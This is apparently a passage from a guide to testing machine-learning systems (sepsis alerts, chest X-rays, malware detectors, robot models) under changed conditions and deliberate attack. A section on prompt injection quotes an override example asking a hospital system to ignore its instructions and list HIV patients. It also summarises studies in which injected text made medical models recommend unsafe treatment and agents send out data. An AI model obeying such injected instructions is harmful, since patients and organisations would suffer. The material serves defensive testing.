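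Readers of such a study also need to know which patients it excluded. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. The harm may be smaller than this suggests, because patients met the criteria only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so staff already suspected an infection.

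Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much a model's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined. They ran a locally trained version of the second model at nine hospitals around Boston without showing its alerts to staff, so the alerts could not influence the labels. They then scored the same predictions, from 198,494 hospital visits, against three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the area under the curve from 0.85 to 0.94.

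With the definition used to train the model, the overall area under the curve was 0.89. But 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Ranking a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle is easy, and including many such comparisons raises the area under the curve. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75. The lower number is a better guide for ward staff, who care mostly about comparisons between patients who are all ill enough to be there.

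This was also a test by date, because the training data came from early 2023 and the test data from March to August 2024. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance over those months. However, results from a period without sudden changes are weak evidence of how a model will perform after one. No test on patients from 2019, for example, could have included COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported too many alerts.

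### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the collected data without being a sign of what matters. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found one by combining data from two hospitals. They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Its area under the curve was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

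The network could have earned much of its high score by identifying the hospital each image came from. The researchers trained another network to do only that, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. A trivial method that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

Testing the pneumonia network on each hospital separately removes this advantage, since all the images then come from the same place. The network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so its result in Indiana was no worse than its results at the original hospitals. The pooled figure of 0.931 was too high. A subgroup test would have shown this without any data from Indiana, but a random split of the pooled data could not.

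To check the explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When it was ten times as common in one as in the other, the network scored higher on the pooled data but not in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia. For the first network, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

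Research on COVID-19 repeated the mistake on a larger scale. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) traced which parts of an image affected the output of several systems trained this way. The systems relied on differences between the collections instead of signs of disease, and did badly at new hospitals. Developers can avoid the problem by taking both kinds of image from the same hospitals and machines. If that is impossible, they can at least check how well a model predicts the diagnosis from the source of the image alone.

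### Malware detectors and the calendar

Random splits cause a different error in malware research. If a dataset covers three years, a random split puts some of the newest malware in the training set and some of the oldest in the test set. The detector then learns from families of malware that did not yet exist when the test files appeared, which no real detector can do. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, argued that this had inflated many published results for Android malware, some of which reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. The F1 score combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) and sensitivity:

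F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

*TESSERACT* sets three conditions for a fair test. All training files must be older than all test files. The malicious and harmless files in each test period must come from the same dates, because otherwise a detector can succeed by recognising how old a file is. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware. Pendlebury and colleagues applied these conditions to three published detectors, using about 129,000 apps from a three-year period, and confirmed that the earlier results were too optimistic.

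The share of malware in the test set affects a detector's precision and F1 score, even if its accuracy on malicious apps and on harmless apps stays the same. Suppose it catches 90% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half the test apps are malicious, its precision is 95% and its F1 score is 0.92. If 10% are malicious, precision falls to 67% and the F1 score to 0.77.

To summarise decay, *TESSERACT* averages a score over the months after training. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months, the area under time is

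AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

A detector with F1 scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 in four successive months has an AUT of 0.80, the same as one that stays at 0.80 throughout. The first suits a company that retrains its detector every month, but a company that rarely retrains would do better with the second. Buyers should therefore ask for the monthly F1 scores as well as the AUT.

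Newer work has also found fast decay in performance. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

Even a test in chronological order can be unrealistic, because antivirus labels change as vendors catch up with new malware. Researchers should use the latest labels for the test files, since these are more accurate. They should label the training files using only the labels available on the date when training would have taken place. Otherwise, the detector learns from information that a real developer would not have had.

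### When the outcome becomes rarer

The share of cases matters just as much for alerts. Suppose a sepsis alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis passes it on to one where 2% do. For every 1,000 patients, the alerts are as follows:

| | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
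| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

This is pure label shift. The model separates patients with and without sepsis equally well at both hospitals, but staff at the second see about six false alerts for every correct one, compared with about one at the first. A hospital can do this calculation with its own sepsis rate before installing an alert.

The calculation is wrong if the patients also differ in other ways. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, sepsis occurred in 2.7% of hospitalisations of people aged 34 to 69 and in 7.0% of those of people over 69. The positive predictive value was 15.6% in the younger group. It would have been about 33% in the older group if only the frequency of sepsis had differed, but it was 13.7%. Specificity was 91.1% in the younger group and 67.8% in the older one, probably because many older patients have abnormal readings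 for reasons other than sepsis. A hospital with many elderly patients therefore needs to measure sensitivity and specificity itself.

Such measurements require enough patients with sepsis. The youngest group in the same study had only 54 cases, and the model caught 35.2% of them. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. A hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis needs about 5,000 admissions to collect 100 cases, and even then a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

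Some events are so rare that nearly every alarm for them is false. In October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old's crisp packet as a possible weapon. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him. School security staff had already reviewed the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert, which supplies the system, expressed regret but said the process had functioned as intended.

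A made-up example with generous assumptions shows why we should expect such errors. Suppose that a school's cameras check 100,000 objects a day, that the detector wrongly flags one harmless object in a million, and that somebody brings a visible gun to the school once every five years. Over those five years, or about 900 school days, the detector raises 90 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. A laboratory test with equal numbers of guns and harmless objects would give this detector an almost perfect score. For very rare outcomes, testers should instead run the system in ordinary conditions for a few weeks and report the number of false alarms per day. They should also test the human review, because at Kenwood the reviewers reached the right answer and the police still came.

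### Changing the scene in front of a robot

In a simulator, robotics researchers can repeat the same task and change one condition at a time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LIBERO-Plus* with ten vision-language-action models on a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. They varied the object layout, the main camera's position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the image noise. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for five of the models.

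| Model | No change | Camera | Arm position | Wording | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 |

The paper's summary describes success rates dropping from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Several models did drop that far, including three in this table, but four of the ten models still succeeded in more than 57% of runs after the camera changes. Fei and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a second camera on the robot's wrist, and OpenVLA-OFT did far worse without one.

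The wrist camera may also have made the test too easy, because it stayed in place while the main camera moved. In a real workplace, either camera can be knocked. Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) observed in *AnyCamVLA* that moving the wrist camera by 3 cm can halve the success rate. On a set of long simulated tasks, the π0.5 model succeeded in 49.0% of runs on average when they moved the main camera and in 28.6% when they moved the wrist camera. A buyer who had read only tests that move the main camera might rely on the wrist camera to protect against camera shifts, without knowing that moving the wrist camera can also cause failures.

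The fairly good results for rewording are also misleading because the models coped with new wording largely by ignoring the instruction. Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. They then changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the original object. Testers who want to know whether a system is robust to irrelevant changes therefore also need to make relevant ones and check that its behaviour changes.

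Average success rates can hide changes in individual runs. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the GR00T N1.5 model on longer household tasks such as washing lettuce. They ran each task twice from the same starting point and with the same random numbers, changing only the lighting, the camera angle, the position of the robot's base or the sharpness of the image. Under one camera change, four of the 80 runs went from success to failure and four went from failure to success, so the success rate stayed the same.

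Wang and colleagues also recorded how far each run got. A moderate camera change and a slight blur each lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points. But among runs that failed only because of the change, 36.4% of those with the blur failed at the first stage, compared with 19.0% of those with the camera change. The stage at which a run fails matters for safety as well as for repair, because a robot that stops before picking up a bowl does less damage than one that drops it halfway to the cupboard.

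The study covers one model and four tasks because success rates for the others were too low even before the researchers changed the conditions. GR00T N1.5 succeeded in at least 12 of 20 attempts on only four of the 16 candidate tasks. Two other models succeeded in only one and two of 40 attempts, respectively. So for many household tasks, the main problem is still a low success rate under ordinary conditions.

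### Whether simulated changes predict real ones

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of tests without putting anyone at risk, but a model that withstands simulated changes may not withstand real ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often brought little or no robustness to natural ones, such as newly collected photographs.

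Results for robots are more encouraging. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built simulated copies of particular real set-ups, closely matching the appearance and the control of the arm. Success in the copies correlated strongly with success on the real robots, and the copies also reproduced the models' sensitivity to several kinds of change. The results probably differ because the researchers built the simulator to match a known place, while noise added to a photograph does not represent any particular place.

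In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested one method both in simulation and on a real robot arm. The method trains a robot to choose the same action when it sees the same scene from different angles. They blocked the wrist camera throughout so the robot could not rely on it. In simulation, a model trained with a fixed camera succeeded in 16.8% of runs after camera changes, and one trained with the new method succeeded in 87.2%. On the real arm, which did three tabletop tasks, the method raised the success rate from 53.3% to 74.4% when the camera was in an unfamiliar position. The method helped in both settings, but the simulated success rates did not match those on the real robot. The tasks and camera positions also differed between the two settings, and there were only ten real runs for each task and position.

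This suggests using simulation to compare models and find weak points, and real runs to estimate the failure rate. Simulation can also help testers choose which real runs to do. If success in simulation drops sharply once the camera has moved more than 10 cm, testers can concentrate their few real runs around that distance.

A poor result after a camera change may also be easy to fix. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, raised success from new viewpoints from 48.5% to 90.8% by adjusting a small part of the model, using one human demonstration per task. The test should therefore match how the owner will run the robot. If a technician will recalibrate it whenever a camera moves, the test should use the recalibrated robot. If nobody will notice that the camera has moved, the relevant result is the lower one, measured without recalibration.

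Medical language models raise the same doubt because they are usually tested with exam questions. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, describes a review of more than 500 studies, of which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. In another study, researchers replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell sharply, by more than a third for some models. Part of the fall may be because ruling out every option is harder than recognising the right one. But doctors have to diagnose patients without a list of options, so exam accuracy that depends on seeing the right answer does not show that a model can make a diagnosis.

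### When ordinary accuracy is a good guide

Testing under changed conditions is expensive, and sometimes the ordinary test is enough to choose between models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the ordinary accuracy of many models against their accuracy on shifted data. With suitably scaled axes, the points lay close to a straight line for several datasets of everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of wild animals. This held across different model designs and amounts of training. Most models were less accurate on the shifted data, but those that did better on the ordinary test also did better there.

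The pattern was weaker for some artificial image changes and for a set of tissue images in which the test slides came from a different hospital from the training slides. The X-ray experiment by Zech and colleagues suggests one explanation. A model can become more accurate by learning signs of disease, which helps at any hospital, or by learning to recognise the hospital, which helps only at hospitals that supplied its training data.

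The robot results also show no linear relationship between success rates under ordinary and changed conditions. Of the ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, π0-fast had the third-lowest success rate under ordinary conditions and the highest after camera changes. UniVLA's success rate was almost ten percentage points higher than π0-fast's under ordinary conditions but only 4.3% after the camera had moved.

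Even where a line exists, it is least useful for choosing between the best models. It describes a trend across models that range from poor to excellent, while a buyer usually compares a few with nearly equal scores. Among those, the scatter around the line can outweigh the difference in ordinary accuracy, and underspecified training can produce models that score alike on the ordinary test but perform differently under changed conditions. A buyer can check for this by running all the candidates on a modest set of examples from the place of use. If they rank in the same order as on the ordinary test, later versions of the same models may need less local testing. If they do not, the ordinary score should carry little weight in the choice.

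## Testing the system against deliberate attack

An attacker chooses changes to make a system fail, so testers have to search for failures as an attacker would. This goes beyond testing ordinary changes, such as a darker image or a moved camera. Testers first have to decide which attacker to imitate.

### Writing the threat model

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) considers who moves first and whether the contest repeats, in addition to the attacker's aim, knowledge and permitted changes. If attackers must commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. Attackers can study a fixed model for as long as they like if the defender releases it first. Malware authors and antivirus companies take turns, so a malware detector needs fast updates as well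 as good accuracy.

The entries below are plausible starting points for three systems. The first is a program that checks medical images before an insurer pays a claim, chosen over a sepsis alert because it is more obvious who would attack it.

| | Image check for insurance claims | Malware detector | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Payment for treatment the patient did not need | Run a malicious program | Make the car miss a stop sign |
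| Knowledge | Perhaps the public model it was built from | A purchased copy of the product | What anyone can see on the street |
| Permitted changes | Edits that leave the image looking like the same patient's | Any rewriting that keeps the program working | Anything a person can do to a street |
| Attempts | A few, with a risk of audit | Almost unlimited, in private | A few, in public |

The number of attempts an attacker can make affects how testers should interpret a success rate. An attack that works once in a thousand tries is good enough for a malware author with a private copy of the detector, but useless to someone who has to stand at a junction and alter a road sign each time.

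Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as "white-box" (the attacker knows the model's internals) or "black-box" (the attacker can at most send inputs and see answers). These labels are too loose for a test report, so it is safer to list what the attacker knows and can access. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found that white-box attackers had the training data in some papers but not in others.

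### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for such attacks under the number AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that predict or classify, it distinguishes three goals: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information from it. For generative systems, such as chatbots, it adds misuse, which means getting round the restrictions that the developer built in.

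The stage of an attack matters because an attacker can also interfere before the system is in use. Evasion means altering an input to a finished model, while poisoning means tampering with the training data or the model itself. A malware detector is exposed to both, because attackers can alter the files it scans and its developers keep retraining it on outside files, some of them written by attackers. Testing the finished detector on altered files would miss poisoning.

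The taxonomy is a useful checklist, and a team that leaves out a category should be able to explain why. Using it is voluntary, and NIST does not recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends on how the system is used.

### The attacker's problem in numbers

Let f be the model, x an input, y the correct answer and L a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a permitted set Δ:

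maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ

Suppose that a malware detector adds up 1,000 features of a file, each with a weight of 0.01, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. An attacker who lowers every feature by 0.05 lowers the score by

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5

A file that scored 0.4 above the threshold now passes, although no single feature changed much. If a coin toss had decided whether each feature went up or down by 0.05, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 0.016, some thirty times less than under the attack. This is why a system can withstand a lot of random noise in testing and still be easy to attack.

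The usual explanation for why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, according to Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, is that many are built from linear parts, even though the networks themselves aren't linear. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possibility, that the models rely on features that predict the answer but that people don't perceive.

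A tester can calculate the worst case exactly for the linear detector. This is usually impractical for a neural network, so testers search for attacks instead, often by following the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest). Gilmer and colleagues point out that because a search can miss attacks, measured robustness is an upper limit that a better search may lower.

The set of changes the attacker is permitted to make matters as much as the search, and most of the work in a good test goes into defining that set correctly. If the attacker in the example can alter only 100 of the features, the same small changes shift the score by 0.05, and the system still catches the file.

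### Files, patient records and street scenes

Much of the research uses photographs and lets the attacker change each pixel by a small amount. This limit is mathematically convenient, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible. The size of the pixel changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it counts as a large change because it alters most of the pixel values.

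When the input is software, an attacker cannot edit the features directly. The detector converts a file into a list of numbers, and there is generally no way to convert an altered list back into a working program. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) therefore define the permitted set in terms of real objects. They ask which alterations the attacker can make automatically, whether the altered object still does its job, whether it would look genuine to a person inspecting it, and whether the alteration survives ordinary processing such as the removal of unused code.

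These constraints can make an attack harder, but they also remove limits that never applied to real attackers. A malware author can change any number of features as long as the program still works. Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on two Android malware detectors, one of them hardened so that an attacker would have to change more features. With full knowledge of both detectors, they altered malicious apps by adding code from harmless ones. Every app that their tools could process without crashing got past both detectors. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

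The hardened detector forced the attacker to change more features, so it was more robust by the usual measure, but this made no difference to whether the attack succeeded. Before any attack, the hardened detector also caught fewer of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, 4,108 compared with the ordinary detector's 5,330. The experiment was limited to simple linear detectors that examined an app's code without running it. The researchers checked that the altered apps still worked by starting them on an emulator, but they did not test everything the apps could do.

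Someone who can write to a patient record can commit fraud by adding a diagnosis, so they would have little reason to change every blood test by 1%. Finlayson and colleagues describe a subtler possibility, in which a clinic selects billing codes that are each truthful but together produce an unusually high payment. This would not count as a large change under any measure of distance between records.

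### Who would attack a medical system

Money is the most likely motive. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before paying, which would give clinics a reason to make the algorithm confirm a diagnosis and insurers a reason to make it reject one. A company testing a drug could also gain from manipulating an algorithm's reading of scans if regulators accepted that reading as evidence that the drug worked.

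To test whether such attacks were feasible, they built three image classifiers modelled on leading systems of the time, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and skin cancer. They tried changes too small to see and visible patches. Attacks succeeded against all three classifiers, with and without full access to the model.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that an insurer could catch a dishonest clinic submitting another patient's scan by comparing it with earlier images, because retinas, chest X-rays and skin photographs are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. An altered image of the right patient would pass that check. Medical images are also taken in standard positions and lighting, so an alteration does not have to work under changing conditions as it would on a street.

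The argument depends on how much the algorithm decides. If a doctor also has to examine the patient, the fraud needs a dishonest doctor, who has easier methods. The risk is greatest where the program's output alone triggers a payment. A sepsis alert is at low risk because it uses laboratory results and nurses' measurements, and anyone able to falsify those could harm the patient more directly.

### Prompt injection in hospitals and offices

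An attacker needs no mathematics for prompt injection, which works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. In direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instruction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of somebody telling a hospital system to ignore its instructions and list all patients with HIV. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in a document, image or message that a user asks the model to read, so an honest user can trigger the attack.

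Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, made 594 attempts to attack four commercial models that interpret images and text. All four were susceptible. Some of the injected instructions were hidden in medical images in a form that a human observer would not readily notice, so a doctor looking at the same scan would have had no obvious reason to distrust the model's answer.

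Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. The injected text was meant to make the model recommend unsafe treatment. It succeeded in 94.4% of trials, and in 91.7% of those with the most dangerous recommendations, such as giving a pregnant patient thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. These figures measure how often the attack succeeds once an attacker can insert text into the conversation. A hospital would have to assess separately how easily someone could get that access.

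The same weakness is more serious in agents, which are language models that can use tools. An injected instruction can make a chatbot write something false, but Qi and colleagues note that it can make an agent run code or send data out. The danger with the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's office assistant was that data could be sent out.

Agents that help security staff are hard to protect from prompt injection because their job is to read what attackers have written. This includes suspicious emails and also system logs, which contain text chosen by outsiders, such as the user name in a failed login or the name of an uploaded file. An injection in a log could try to persuade the agent that an intrusion was harmless. The organisation cannot remove all hostile text from the agent's input, because the agent needs some of it as evidence.

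A low success rate is little comfort when an attacker can send many messages. If one injected email in 100 works and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 500 works is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Testers should report the chance that an attack succeeds over a realistic number of attempts. They also need to record what the agent did, not just what it wrote, since it may send out a confidential file and then write a sensible summary. A test can use harmless targets, such as a dummy file that the agent has no reason to open.

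### Malware and intrusion detectors in use

A malware detector is usually one part of a larger system, so testing it alone can miss weaknesses in other parts. Gmail uses a machine-learning model to identify the type of each attached file and pass it to a suitable malware detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled this model in 90% of cases, which could send the file to the wrong detector and let it through. The researchers then strengthened the model. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes fooled the new version in only 20% of cases, and Google put it into use.

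Network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of attack in network traffic, seem harder to attack with the methods used on images. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see the model's gradients and that the detector is not designed to answer their queries. The features also depend on one another. For example, changing the number of packets in a connection also changes its size and duration. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that models are even harder to attack when they change through retraining.

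Neither point rules out simpler attacks. The 2026 paper describes blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack. An outsider may also get some feedback without querying the detector, for instance by noticing which connections get blocked. A good result against gradient attacks is therefore not enough, and a test of an intrusion detector should also include crude changes to real traffic.

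### Altered signs and robot patches

Vassilev and colleagues describe the best-known attack on a driving system, in which Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on real stop signs to fool a road-sign classifier. The classifier gave the wrong answer the researchers wanted in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. But it only had to name a sign, whereas a robotaxi must first find the sign in a whole scene. Vassilev and colleagues consider systems that detect signs more difficult to attack, because the attack has to work at several sizes and positions at once.

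Gilmer and colleagues object that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which needs no expertise and works against any camera. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. That is a good reason to test missing signs first. Stickers that alter a sign still matter, because people quickly notice and replace a sign on the ground, while an altered one may stay in place for weeks. A stop sign that a car misreads as a speed limit may also be more dangerous than a missing one, if the car's map shows a junction there and its software is cautious when it detects no sign.

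Robot arms that run vision-language-action models can be attacked through the camera or the text instruction. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that placing a small coloured patch in the camera's view reduced success on simulated tasks by as much as 100%. *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (Jones, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered text given once at the start could make commonly used models produce any movement they were capable of, and that the effect often persisted as the robot continued.

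Testers can realistically assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the model, since several widely used robot models are public and a company may build its product on one of them. Physical access limits attackers more, because a patch has to be in the robot's view, which is easier to arrange in a shop than in a locked factory.

The drop in task success is also an incomplete measure of danger, because a robot arm can finish its task and still swing past somebody's head, or fail by freezing and hurt nobody. Testers can instead search for the patch or instruction that produces the lowest margin on a formal safety rule, such as the speed limit near people, whether or not the robot completes its task.

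### Why the tester must know the defence

Once developers add a defence, the old attacks are no longer a fair test, because attackers will adjust to it. Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an adaptive attack. Suppose the owner of the linear malware detector rounds its scores to whole numbers before anyone sees them. Nudging one feature at a time no longer changes the visible score, so a search that relies on this fails, and a standard attack tool would report that the detector was secure. But the weights are the same as before, and lowering every feature by 0.05 still moves the underlying score by 0.5, so an attacker who knows about the rounding can work around it.

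*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes this pattern in real defences, which blocked the usual search for errors without removing the errors. When researchers re-examined published defences with adaptive attacks, most turned out to be much weaker than first reported. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that work on language models risks repeating the pattern. Vassilev and colleagues regard adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which build resistance into the model, as among the few approaches that have held up.

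A buyer can spot some weak tests without running an attack. An attacker who knows more about a model can always do what a less informed one does, so extra knowledge should never make an attack less successful. If a report shows the defence doing better against the better-informed attacker, the testers probably searched poorly for attacks. Likewise, an attacker who may cause any error should succeed at least as often as one who needs a particular error. Gilmer and colleagues found results that broke these rules in several published papers.

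Assuming a fully informed attacker is reasonable even when a product's design is secret, because secrets leak and an attacker can often do without them. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, and that attacks designed on one model often work on another. Apruzzese and colleagues nevertheless see value in defences that stop only poorly informed attackers, since such attackers are more common. A test report can reflect both views by giving separate results for attackers who know the defence and attackers who don't. Results against uninformed attackers can justify a defence as a way to reduce everyday attacks, but only results against informed attackers are evidence of how it would perform against a determined opponent.

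### How often attackers do this

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved computed adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector identifies phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for thousands of pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found old tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring a company's logo.

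They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure the effort behind an attack in queries, but a criminal may care more about the hours it takes.

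This evidence is more reliable on the methods attackers use than on how often they succeed. The phishing study covered pages that the detector was unsure about, so its sample would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. A database of reported incidents has a similar gap, because a victim may never learn why a detector missed something. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty on a conference poster, where they write that attackers may compute gradients after all, but that nobody can prove it yet.

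Attacks are common if we count every input that somebody designed to cause an error. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verifies identities for American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. Prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. By contrast, many of the documented attacks on commercial malware and email filters are researchers' demonstrations, and Vassilev and colleagues state that these did not lead to attacks in the wild.

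Both sides are largely right about different things. Gilmer and Apruzzese and their colleagues have good evidence that criminals prefer easy methods, so testers should try those first. But this evidence is no reason to worry less about prompt injection, which anyone who can write an email can attempt. EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft has repaired, shows that a product used by ordinary companies was vulnerable to prompt injection, but not that criminals had exploited the flaw.

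How much to spend on resistance also depends on the cost of a successful attack. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one that is less accurate on normal inputs. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on anything else. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least

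95% − (95% × 1%) = 94.05%

That leaves less than one percentage point to lose, before counting the extra cost of training. They conclude that most companies do not need a robust model and can often manage the risk in other ways.

If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, and the other assumptions stay the same, the robust model could give up almost nine points of accuracy and still break even. The 1% could also rise, because criminals tend to return to a target once an attack has worked. A company that filters advertising emails can probably accept the first calculation. The owner of a robot arm should be much more cautious, even if attacks are very rare, because one successful attack could kill somebody. A separate laser scanner that stops the arm when people are near may still be a cheaper protection than a more robust camera model.

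## Training for robustness

When tests show that a system fails in changed conditions or under attack, its developers can train it with those conditions in mind. Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Rare cases hardly affect the average, so the model can do badly on them. Robust training instead considers a set 𝒬 of distributions that the system might meet, and minimises the loss on the worst of them:

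minimise over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ L(θ; x, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, L is the loss on one example, and E_Q is the average over examples drawn from the distribution Q. Developers mainly have to decide which distributions to include in the set. If the set is too small, the system will meet conditions that training left out. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that training on too large a set prepares the model for implausible conditions and makes it perform worse under likely ones.

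| Method | Conditions it covers | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and domain randomisation | Variations they can generate | A simulator or a way to edit the data |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Any mixture of known groups | The group of every training example |
| Domain generalisation | New places that share something with the training places | Data from several places |
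| Adversarial training | Permitted changes to each input | A strong attack to train against |
| Randomised smoothing | Changes up to a calculated size | Many runs of the model per input |
| Formal verification | Every input in a stated range | A fairly small network |
| Large-scale pretraining | No stated set | Very large and varied datasets |

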